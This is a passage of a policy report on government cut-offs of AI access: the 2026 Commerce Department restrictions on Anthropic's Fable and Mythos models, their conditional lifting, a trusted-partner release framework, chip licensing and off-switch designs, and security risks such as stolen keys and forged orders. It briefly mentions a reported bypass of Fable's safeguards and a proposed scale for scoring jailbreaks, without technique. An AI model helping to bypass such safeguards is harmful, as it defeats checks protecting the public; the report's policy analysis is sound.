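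The way the order was made makes the judgement behind it harder to trust. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one (S&P Global, 2026). After reports that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, he denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on the government's evaluation of the risks. He said the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does such evaluations. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers have tested both the old and the new safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong.

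It is also unclear whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, the administration maintains that the company failed to respond seriously to the warnings. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily. Anthropic said on the night of the order that it had received only verbal evidence. Any cure period lasted at most three days, because Fable had gone on sale only that Tuesday.

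Four members of Congress, two from each party, questioned Lutnick on 18 June in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concerns, whether the developer had received the facts and a chance to respond, and whether unrestricted models had the same abilities. They also asked who would decide to restore access, and by what criteria.

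### What users lost

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the government to lift the restrictions. Baran reports that more than 100 researchers objected, complaining that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work. Axios reports that the loss of access also weakened the cyber capabilities of American allies.

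The harm is difficult to measure. Anthropic defended Fable by saying that older models could find the same flaws, and if so, defenders could have used those models too. But that comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, and Fable's other users lost a model that was better at many kinds of work. Losing Mythos probably hurt defenders more, because Anthropic describes it as better than any other model at finding vulnerabilities, and they could not replace it by switching to a competitor.

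The reported bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, so it does not explain why the order also covered Mythos. A possible reason is that US officials thought Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). If that was the main worry, the government could have asked Anthropic to remove one partner. Anthropic had chosen each partner organisation, so this would not have required checking the nationality of hundreds of millions of people.

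Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5 in June, but DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, connects this to a different conflict. The Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let the department use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government was thus restricting both who could buy from Anthropic and whom Anthropic could sell to, for different reasons.

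### The letters of 26 and 30 June

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the order. On 26 June, Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards" were in place and removed the licence requirement for some users of Mythos 5, while Fable remained offline. The change applied only to the more than 100 American companies and government agencies listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

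The more protected model therefore stayed unavailable while the less protected one returned. This makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model. Commerce could examine a hundred institutions, whereas Fable's safety depended on how well its classifiers worked when anonymous members of the public used it.

Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed. He could have removed a hospital from the annex even if neither it nor Anthropic had done anything wrong. Anthropic would then again have needed a licence to serve the hospital's foreign employees, and would probably have cut off the whole hospital rather than check each employee.

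The list mattered for only four days, because on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the June controls on both models for all users. The letter, addressed to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, is based on three commitments. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on a copy seen by Reuters, Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity.

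The 30 June letter widened the reservation. Commerce can reconsider and reimpose a licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to the letter's final paragraph, as quoted by Spencer Fane. The earlier letter mentioned only changed circumstances.

Anthropic published a more detailed set of promises the same day. It will give government partners early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. An outsider could check some of these promises, such as whether Anthropic handed over a model before release. Others are matters of opinion, such as whether reporting a jailbreak four days after discovering it counts as "quickly". Spencer Fane points out that the specific terms of the commitments haven't been disclosed,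 so the public can't tell which broken promises would count towards a breach.

### Is it a snapback clause?

The 30 June letter resembles a snapback clause because it lifts a restriction, attaches conditions and warns that the restriction could return. But under the letter the models stay available unless Commerce acts, whereas under a snapback clause inaction brings the restriction back.

| | Resolution 2231 on Iran | Commerce letter of 30 June |
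|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Complaint of significant non-performance | Broken commitment or changed circumstances |
| Who decides | One participant can start the process; the Security Council can vote to stop it | Commerce alone |
| Warning period | 30 days | None promised |
| If nobody acts | Sanctions return after the complaint | Models stay available |
| What returns | Six named sanctions resolutions | A licence requirement of unspecified scope |
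| How it ends | A new Council resolution | Another letter |

"Reserved power to reimpose" would be a more accurate name than "snapback". Anthropic benefits from the difference if officials are distracted or divided, because its models stay online while they delay. In other respects the company has less protection than Iran had. Iran had 30 days after a complaint, while Anthropic had about 90 minutes in June. According to Spencer Fane, the letter also promises no notice, hearing or appeal and sets no criteria for reimposing the restrictions.

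The reservation may add little to the government's legal power, because if Commerce had the authority to send the June letter, it could presumably send another without reserving the right. The reservation does give Anthropic a stronger reason to keep its promises. A company that breaks a voluntary pledge normally risks only embarrassment, but Anthropic now risks losing two products. Anthropic also has to report malicious activity that could itself count as a change in circumstances.

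An agreed scale for jailbreak severity would make such a power more predictable. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker needs to use it, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June technique would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same things. Commerce has not tied reimposing controls to any such score, and the companies drafting the scale would have an interest in setting a high threshold for government action.

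### Trusted partners and the release framework

Ten days before the order to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which the director of the NSA identifies by testing their cyber capabilities against a classified benchmark. Under the framework, a developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing such a model to other trusted partners, and works with the government to choose those partners.

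The executive order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence for releasing AI models. Critics have said the June action contradicts this promise. Strictly, the sentence limits only that section, and Lutnick relied on export law. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer will also consider the government's powers outside that section. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the executive order's route.

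On 26 June, before the framework existed, OpenAI complied with a government request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports OpenAI's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The administration cleared a broad launch around 8 July.

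This kind of delay does less damage than a withdrawal. OpenAI's customers had to wait for a model, but none of them had yet built a product on it, and no running task failed. A government that worries about a model's capabilities therefore has good reason to raise its concerns before release. But doing so may hold back a safe model for weeks, and the people who would have benefited may never know that it could have helped them.

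Officials describe their role differently from the companies. In July, CNBC reported that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. A White House official replied that the administration does not approve AI releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Approving a list of customers is not quite the same as approving a release, but a customer missing from the list is denied access either way.

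The White House completed the framework in early August and showed it to selected companies without publishing it. People briefed on the contents told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that it covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release, and only if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the framework limits employees' access to a model, requires secure storage and calls for detailed logs of who uses it.

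Those logs would make a precise cut-off much easier than it was in June. If one reviewer misused a model, the developer could remove that person and see what they had done with it. The developer loses this precision at public release, when it is again serving millions of people it can't fully identify.

The framework also explicitly leaves open models unrestricted once their developers have released them. This may encourage a developer that dislikes the review to publish its model's weights, after which access to the model could never be cut off.

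Little is known about how a trusted partner could lose its place. The executive order describes how the government and a developer choose partners but not how they remove one. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a company dropped from a list could not use the order as grounds to sue. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", but the rules for getting in were unclear too.

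Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions* that the White House had still not released the framework by 13 October. A partner might lose early access because it had suffered a security breach, had a foreign owner, or was disliked by an official, and outsiders would have trouble telling which. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works, Conner suggests that the administration could secretly approve the Republican National Committee and leave out the Democratic National Committee before an election. He does not allege that this has happened.

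Conner accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model quickly. He wants Congress to grant that power explicitly but temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the decision. Under such a law, the government could still have taken Fable offline on a Friday evening, but it would have had to disclose the restriction and defend it before a judge. Lawmakers would need to set short deadlines for that review, because the June episode lasted less than three weeks.

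## Licences enforced inside the chip

Once a chip is in the buyer's building, the seller can't log in or turn off the power, so a cut-off depends on the owner or a local authority. Some owners also keep their machines offline, so a message from the seller would never arrive.

Offline licensing would make a sold chip depend on licences that the seller or a government still controls. Chip-design software already depends on expiring keys in this way, but AI chips don't. An H100 that never contacts Nvidia again will keep running until it breaks.

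### How a licensed chip would work

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a deliberately minimal version of the scheme. It changes only the chip's *firmware*, the built-in software that starts a device and controls its basic functions. Suppose a research institute in Jakarta owns one of these chips.

1. The chip has a unique identity number, which the institute can read but can't easily change.
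2. The institute sends this number to a regulator, which returns a licence. This is a small file containing the chip's number, a serial number for the licence itself and a budget of work. The regulator signs it with a *private key*, a secret code that only the regulator holds.
3. When the chip starts up, its firmware looks for an unused licence. It uses a matching *public key* to confirm that the regulator signed the file. It also checks that the licence is for this chip, that its serial number is higher than any used before, and that the budget is a sensible number.
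4. The chip records the serial number in protected memory, so that the same licence can't count twice, and adds the budget to a meter.
5. The chip works normally while the meter counts down.
6. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. If there isn't one, it displays an error message and does no more computing.

The institute could request the licence by email and carry it to the machine on a memory stick, so the chip never has to go online. Petrie leaves open who the regulator should be, but thinks it probably shouldn't be the chip maker, which might approve a doubtful customer to avoid bad publicity.

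Some proposals measure the budget in operations, the individual calculations a chip performs. Petrie's design instead counts the chip's clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace its work. Every AI chip can already count them, and they correspond closely to the time the chip has been in use. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, which last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for an AI chip.

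Even honest owners lose the rest of a chip's current licence whenever the chip powers off, so a restart on the second day would waste most of a week-long licence. The institute would therefore want spare licences ready, especially if it trained large models. The chips in a big training job work in step, so one chip without a licence could hold up thousands of others.

### Refusing to renew and sending an off command

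To cut the institute off, the regulator stops issuing licences. The chip then uses up its budget and stops without receiving any message. With an off command, the chip would keep running until the command reached it.

An off command can work in seconds, at a moment the sender chooses, but the chip stays on if the network is down. Engineers call this *fail-open* because the system keeps working when it can't reach the authority that approves its use. Offline licensing is *fail-closed*, so a long failure at the regulator would stop even chips whose owners had followed every rule.

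Like the Iranian snapback, offline licensing takes effect if nobody acts, so it suits a regulator that expects the owner not to cooperate. An off command is better when the regulator needs to stop a particular job the same day and can rely on the owner to keep the machine connected.

### How long a cut-off takes

After the regulator's last licence, the chip can run for as long as its remaining budget lasts:

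time to stop = unused budget ÷ rate of use

Take a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, about the peak speed of an H100 working with 16-bit numbers. A budget for 30 days at full speed is:

10^15 × 86,400 seconds a day × 30 days ≈ 2.6 × 10^21 operations

Chips rarely run at full speed, because they spend much of their time waiting for data. A "30-day licence" measured in operations therefore usually lasts longer than 30 days. At 40% utilisation, this chip performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so the budget lasts 75 days. At 10% utilisation, it would last 300 days.

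Petrie's clock cycles reduce this problem because they keep accumulating while the chip waits for data. A calendar expiry date would remove the problem, but the chip would then need a clock that its owner couldn't turn back.

The delay matters more for a large group of chips than for one. Suppose 10,000 of these chips have just received their 30-day budgets when the regulator discovers that their owner is training a prohibited model. Together they can still perform 2.6 × 10^25 operations, more than two and a half times the ceiling for a single training run that Al Ramiah and colleagues mentioned. At 40% utilisation, they would reach that ceiling in 29 days. To prevent this, the regulator would have to keep each chip's unused budget below 10^21 operations, which is less than 12 days' work at full speed.

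Smaller budgets make the cut-off faster but leave less time to fix a fault in the licensing system. An innocent owner that tops up its chips whenever they have used half their budget could be sure of only the remaining half if the regulator's office went offline. The table shows the result for chips at 40% utilisation.

| Budget, in days at full speed | Operations per chip | Longest time to stop a violator | Outage that every compliant owner can survive |
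|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.6 × 10^19 | 2.5 days | 1.25 days |
| 7 | 6.0 × 10^20 | 17.5 days | 8.75 days |
| 30 | 2.6 × 10^21 | 75 days | 37.5 days |
| 90 | 7.8 × 10^21 | 225 days | 112.5 days |

A budget short enough for a quick cut-off can't also tolerate long outages. With one-day budgets, a public holiday at the regulator could shut down a hospital's chips. With 90-day budgets, a violator could keep using its chips for more than seven months. A regulator could give a hospital larger budgets than an unfamiliar company with 10,000 chips, but it would have to be able to tell them apart.

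Spare licences also count towards the unused budget. Petrie suggests that before issuing more, the regulator could ask for cryptographic proof that the chip has used the ones it already has.

### How soon a chip maker could build it

In 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a chip maker could have a firmware-only proof of concept in three months and a more robust version in six. In the best case, the scheme could be in use within a year.

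The chip would need firmware verification, so that it runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer. It would also need rollback protection, which blocks a return to older firmware that lacks the licence check. To record which licences it has used, it would need memory that keeps its contents without power and is hard for the owner to alter. A chip without such memory could instead require fresh approval each time it starts. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has all of these features.

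It is less clear whether the H100 has enough protected memory to spare. Petrie thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of the most secure kind. If each licence used up one bit, a chip with 100 spare bits could accept 100 licences in its lifetime, and each would have to last about 18 days to cover five years. With only 20 spare bits, each licence would have to last about three months, so a government could have to wait longer to cut somebody off.

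Firmware could in principle run on chips that customers already own, but somebody has to install it. Petrie suggests that governments could compel owners to update, or that owners who refuse could lose their warranty or favourable treatment when they next buy chips. Losing a warranty is unlikely to deter smugglers. For chips already sold, the scheme would therefore rely at first on the same control over future purchases that BIS has today.

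Petrie acknowledges that without new hardware the system is vulnerable to physical tampering, but argues that such attacks might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The argument is fairly good when the chips' owner is an ordinary company, but weaker when the owner is a state with its own chip laboratories. US export controls are largely aimed at keeping chips from such states.

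Later assessments have been more cautious. In April 2026, Ansari graded chip licensing that builds on existing commercial security features as "near-term", meaning that it needs engineering work but no fundamental research. The paper gave a lower grade, "requires R&D", to a version that could resist a hostile government with physical access to the chips. Petrie's one-year estimate is for a basic lock and Ansari's lower grade is for one strong enough to enforce a treaty, so the two papers disagree less than they seem to. But Ansari cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms, so work on even a basic lock may not have started.

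Newer proposals would put the licence check in the hardware. In an off-switch design by Petrie, which Ansari describes, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip, and each controls circuitry the chip needs. Each block checks licences independently and disables that circuitry when the allowance runs out. A block takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

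Petrie and colleagues' 2025 proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees instead puts one extra processor and the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processor monitors the chip's instructions and data, so it could enforce more detailed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. If it detected an intrusion, it could erase its secret keys or permanently disable the chip. A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks, but it is a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much the design would slow the chip. Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but they thought strong physical security could take several years and early versions might have to compromise on it.

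A cheaper option would be to adapt the counters that H100s already use to track operations and data traffic. Ansari considers them the weakest choice against a determined opponent, because Nvidia designed them for debugging. They might still be good enough for regulating cooperative cloud companies domestically, while the enclosed processor would be reserved for international agreements.

Ansari also argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, as nuclear inspectors do, because tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. That is sensible for verification but less helpful for a cut-off, because the chip may have been running without a licence for months by the time an inspector finds a broken seal.

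New hardware also takes years to reach customers. Ansari reports an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop the mechanisms, which would then take four more years to become sufficiently widespread. If a company started this month, the mechanisms would reach that point between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips without them would remain in use for some of that time. The delay also gives other countries time to build their own chip industries, and a requirement imposed by the US or its allies would not cover chips designed and made elsewhere.

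### Slowing a chip down

A chip could slow down rather than stop when its licence expires. Ansari describes a proposal from the research organisation RAND in which the chip drops to 1% of its normal performance. A calculation that usually takes an hour would take about four days.

This would make a wrongful or accidental expiry less destructive. The owner could still start the machine, save files, look for the fault and install a new licence. But it wouldn't do much for a service that needs quick answers, such as a hospital's scan-reading system.

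For the largest owners, 1% is still a lot. A company with 100,000 expired H100s would have the raw computing power of 1,000 working ones, or about 15.8 million TPP, which is above the 12 million TPP at which the November rule requires a licence. The expired chips would be far less useful than 1,000 normal ones, though, because splitting the work among 100,000 slow chips would take a great deal of time and electricity.

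RAND compares its scheme to Intel On Demand, through which customers pay to activate features already built into Intel's server processors. The product shows that a company can sell a chip with part of it locked and unlock that part later. But an Intel customer can pay for the missing feature, and the processor is still useful without it. An owner whose AI chip has dropped to 1% has much more reason to attack the lock, particularly if the regulator won't issue a licence at any price.

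Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining are a closer precedent. In 2021 the company began selling graphics cards that slowed down when they detected mining. Petrie thinks licensing would probably be simpler to build, because the chip wouldn't have to recognise the type of work it was doing. By 2022, however, miners had software that restored full speed, even though they were ordinary customers hoping to earn a little more from their cards.

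### Location checks, attestation and link limits

Some mechanisms could support a cut-off without being able to stop a chip themselves. A location check measures how long the chip takes to answer a message from a *landmark server*, a trusted computer at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. If a chip in Johor answers a server in Singapore within two milliseconds, it can be no farther away than:

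300,000 kilometres per second × 0.002 seconds ÷ 2 = 300 kilometres

Guangzhou is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so an answer from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. The chip signs its answer with its own key to show which chip sent it.

A slow answer proves much less, because the chip may be in China or in Johor on a congested network. A location check can therefore confirm that a chip is somewhere permitted, but it can't prove that it isn't. Cutting off every chip that answered late would also cut off owners who only had bad internet connections.

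Ansari rates software-based location checks "near-term" and cites an estimate that several dozen landmark servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says in *The Chip Security Act*, a campaign page supporting the bill, that working prototypes on H100s can locate a chip to within about 50 miles.

Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software already does something similar, using signal delays and routine server data to assess whether chips are at their authorised sites. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*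 (Martin, 2026) reported that Nvidia described this as a way to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion".

Nvidia gave no start date. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that such checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. This is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China but not always Johor from Singapore. The requirement is also an ordinary contract term. Neoclouds that want more chips will presumably comply, but the term does not bind smugglers, because they are not Nvidia's customers.

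*Remote attestation* gives a distant verifier cryptographic proof of what hardware and software a machine is running. Nvidia places a secret key in each H100 when it makes the chip. The chip uses this key to sign a report on its firmware, which the verifier can check. Cloud customers use attestation to confirm that a machine is genuine and correctly set up before they trust it with confidential data. A regulator could use it to confirm that an owner had installed licensing firmware.

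An ordinary attestation report doesn't show whether a chip is training a prohibited model or forecasting the weather. Ansari says the technology might eventually let a developer prove what a chip is doing without revealing the developer's data. But the largest training runs use thousands of GPUs, and Ansari says the protected mode that the technology relies on did not yet support work spread over several.

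A developer could still use attestation to keep some control over a model on a customer's own machines. It could deliver the weights encrypted and release the key only to a chip that had proved it was running approved software. If the software erased the key after each session, the developer could end access by refusing to release it again. The customer would keep the encrypted weights and the use of its chips, but it couldn't run the model. This method relies on the chip's protections holding up, and researchers have repeatedly found flaws in Intel's older version of the technology.

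Another approach limits the speed of links between chips. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange results constantly, so a chip with slow connections is much less useful for training. One proposal, which began with a BIS request for comment, would let chips communicate at full speed within an approved group but at less than 1 gigabyte a second with any chip outside it. At that rate, sharing the full 80 gigabytes of an H100's memory would take at least 80 seconds, compared with less than a fifth of a second over the chip's fastest links, which carry about 450 gigabytes a second in each direction.

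A link limit needs no renewals, so a failure at the regulator wouldn't affect anyone. But a fixed limit isn't revocation, because it restricts good and bad customers alike from the day of sale. Ansari grades limits built into chips as "speculative" and found no published analysis of what limit would block the largest training runs while allowing ordinary scientific computing. New training methods also need less communication between machines, and start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections.

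### What exists today

The available technology is much better at identifying a chip than at stopping it.

| Mechanism | State in December 2026 | Can it stop or slow a sold AI chip? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed firmware and attestation | Shipped in the H100 | No |
| Paid feature activation (Intel On Demand) | Sold for server processors | No, but similar technology might |
| Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence | In use on more than 100,000 GPUs | No |
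| Independent location checks | Prototyped on the H100 | No |
| Offline licensing in firmware | Published design | Yes, if the firmware holds up |
| Off-switches built into the chip | On paper | Yes |
| Enclosed guarantee processor | On paper | Yes |
| Link limits built into the chip | On paper | No, but they would restrict large groups of chips |

A government that wanted to add a cut-off could build on existing technology for the reliable chip identity and trustworthy firmware that a licence check needs. In 2024, however, Sastry and colleagues still called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative", and none of the working products described above is a test of it.

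### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress is close to requiring checks on exported chips. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill-tracking page *Chip Security Act* on wtfvote.us. Supporters then attached it to the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

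Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed. He agreed on 3 December, shortly before a hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren, who said the aim is for exported chips to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

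The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported the next day that the House's final version included the Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. The Act is therefore not yet law.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), the version offered in June, gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The negotiators may have changed some of this wording since. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether somebody has illegally diverted the chip. It could be a location check, a regular inspection, or a statement from a trusted American company that all its chips are accounted for. The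 last two would suit a data centre that keeps its machines offline.

The June text neither requires nor forbids remote disabling. Under one clause, nothing in the section may be construed to "direct" the Commerce Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A second clause applies the same rule to location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. The clauses mean that the Secretary doesn't have to impose these measures, but they don't prohibit the Secretary from doing so.

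The Center for AI Safety Action Fund goes further and says that the Act "explicitly forbids" kill switches, but the passage it quotes from the bill supports only the weaker reading. An explicit ban would reassure Nvidia, which has campaigned under the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware."

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* describes versions of the bill that would have made Commerce assess whether to add mechanisms that slow a chip down or switch it off. The June text doesn't list these among the things to assess, but opponents can point out that it does include "any other method" the Secretary considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use". Offline licensing would fit that description. After the assessment, the Secretary may require "enhanced" mechanisms.

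A company could argue that the Act defines a chip security mechanism largely by its ability to show where a chip is, which an off-switch doesn't do. It could add that Congress mentioned kill switches only to say it wasn't asking for them. These are decent arguments, but the company might struggle to get a court to hear them, because the June text extends the export law's exemption from ordinary judicial review to the new rules. The text also leaves Commerce's other export powers intact, and BIS already attaches conditions to individual licences.

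Any such requirement is years away. If the president signs the bill this month with the June deadlines, Commerce must impose the basic mechanisms by December 2027 and finish its first assessment of enhanced ones by December 2028. It could then take until December 2030 to require them. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that the original bill was much faster, with 180 days for the basic mechanisms. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects that inspections need only be "periodic" and argues that they should be a surprise.

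The bill has become weaker in other ways. In the March version that Rehman quotes, the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism can't confirm that a chip is where it should be. In June this became "may include". Without that duty, BIS might never learn of a failed location check. The June text also lets Commerce waive any of the requirements, with 30 days' notice to Congress. Commerce must first find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security interests. It must also find that it has used all its existing export powers and still not adequately addressed the problems caused by a sufficient supply of foreign chips that the rules don't cover.

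In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him "of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment on his account. The company's decision to make neoclouds use Fleet Intelligence supports Foster's account for rough location checks, but it isn't evidence that a chip maker could add a secure off-switch.

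Chip makers might eventually add licensing voluntarily. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), suggested that security mechanisms could allow larger shipments to more countries. Under the June text, Commerce would recommend where it could relax export rules for chips that have them. Petrie expected chip makers to accept licensing if it let them sell to customers they would otherwise have to refuse. Some governments would reject a chip whose licence a foreign power could let expire, but a buyer whose only alternative was a much slower chip might accept it.

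## Security risks of a remote cut-off

A system for cutting off AI access can fail even when every customer follows the rules. Attackers can steal the keys that authorise access, staff can misuse them, and the machines that check permissions can break down. Such faults may shut down chips that should be running or fail to stop chips that should be cut off. Nobody has yet operated a licensing scheme for AI chips, so most of the evidence comes from older systems that grant or withdraw permission remotely.

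### Stolen signing keys

Al Ramiah and colleagues call forged licences a key risk of offline licensing. The surest way to forge one is to steal the regulator's private key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that a thief could then issue unlimited licences and bypass the off-switch entirely. Honest owners would not notice the theft, because their chips would keep working.

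Even very capable companies lose such keys. In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to forge login tokens and read email at 22 organisations. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, whose department issues US export licences. Microsoft had meant to retire the key two years earlier, and a government review board found in 2024 that the company still didn't know how the hackers had got it.

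A licensing key could also be stolen, and it would be harder to replace. Microsoft could stop accepting the stolen key on its own servers. In Petrie's design, the matching public key is part of the chip's circuitry. This prevents an attacker from replacing it, but it also prevents the regulator from replacing it on chips that customers already own, unless the designers included a spare.

Petrie recommends keeping the private keys in specialised secure hardware and using a different key for each batch of chips. If a million chips were split into ten equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 100,000 of them. The regulator would then have ten keys to guard and back up instead of one.

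### Forged reports and forged orders

An attacker doesn't need the cut-off key if they can trick the regulator into using it wrongly. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) describes attacks on the landmark servers that check a chip's location. An attacker could flood a server with traffic or tamper with its clock, which would distort the distance it calculates.

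They also suggest that if a chip's answers are too slow to rule out a restricted location, regulators could assume the chip is in one. That makes sense against an owner who deliberately delays the answers, but it would also let a competitor frame an honest owner by congesting the owner's internet connection.

Using many landmark servers and repeating the measurements would make this harder. A physical inspection would be better still, because it doesn't depend on the same network. It could take weeks, though, and a real smuggler would keep the chips running in the meantime.

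Attackers can also forge a cut-off order. In 2021, hackers posing as police sent Apple and Meta fake emergency requests and obtained customers' addresses and phone numbers, Bloomberg reported the following year. The hackers exploited companies' efforts to answer quickly when a life may be at risk. The June order gave Anthropic about 90 minutes, enough time to call the Commerce Department on a known number but little else. Digital signatures would make government orders harder to fake, but the signing key would also need protection.

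### Outages

On 12 June 2025, a fault in the system that checks permissions and quotas for Google Cloud disrupted dozens of Google's services and many of its customers' for several hours. A policy update with blank fields had spread around the world within seconds and crashed the system. Google promised to redesign it to fail open, so that requests would go through when a check couldn't run.

Google's outage is a close comparison for rented AI compute, where customers must pass a similar check to use the chips. It is less close for sold chips, whose owners would have some unused licence budget. An outage of a few hours might do them no harm, but a long one could be worse than Google's. After a ransomware attack in October 2023, the British Library's main catalogue stayed offline for about eleven weeks.

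A licensing service would also have to issue licences in large numbers. In one calculation, Petrie assumes that each chip has 1,000 security blocks and that each block needs two licences a day. A million chips would then need two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second.

If the connection failed, owners could send requests by satellite or have somebody carry them on a storage device. Petrie suggests licences should last for days to allow time for this, but that would also give a violator extra days to use the chips. Worse, an attacker could destroy every copy of the licensing key, which would permanently disable the chips. Encrypted backups in different places reduce this risk, but each backup is another copy that somebody could steal.

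### Insiders and coerced operators

In early 2010, more than 100 drivers in Austin, Texas, found that their cars wouldn't start or kept honking. The dealership that sold the cars had fitted them with devices it could control remotely if customers missed payments. Police arrested a former employee who had allegedly logged in with a colleague's account after being laid off.

The lock worked as intended. A cloud company would presumably protect its passwords better than a car dealership, but that wouldn't stop an employee whose job includes suspending accounts from misusing that power. A criminal could also threaten that employee, or a government could order a regulator's staff to refuse licences to a political opponent.

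Obvious safeguards include requiring a second person to approve each cut-off and limiting how many customers one team can disconnect in a day. The daily limit would contain the damage even if both people were dishonest, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency involving thousands of accounts.

### One fault, many users

CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its Windows customers on 19 July 2024. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed machines couldn't download the fix, so technicians had to repair them one by one. It took about ten days to get 99% of them working again. Researchers at the University of California San Diego later found signs of disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals they examined.

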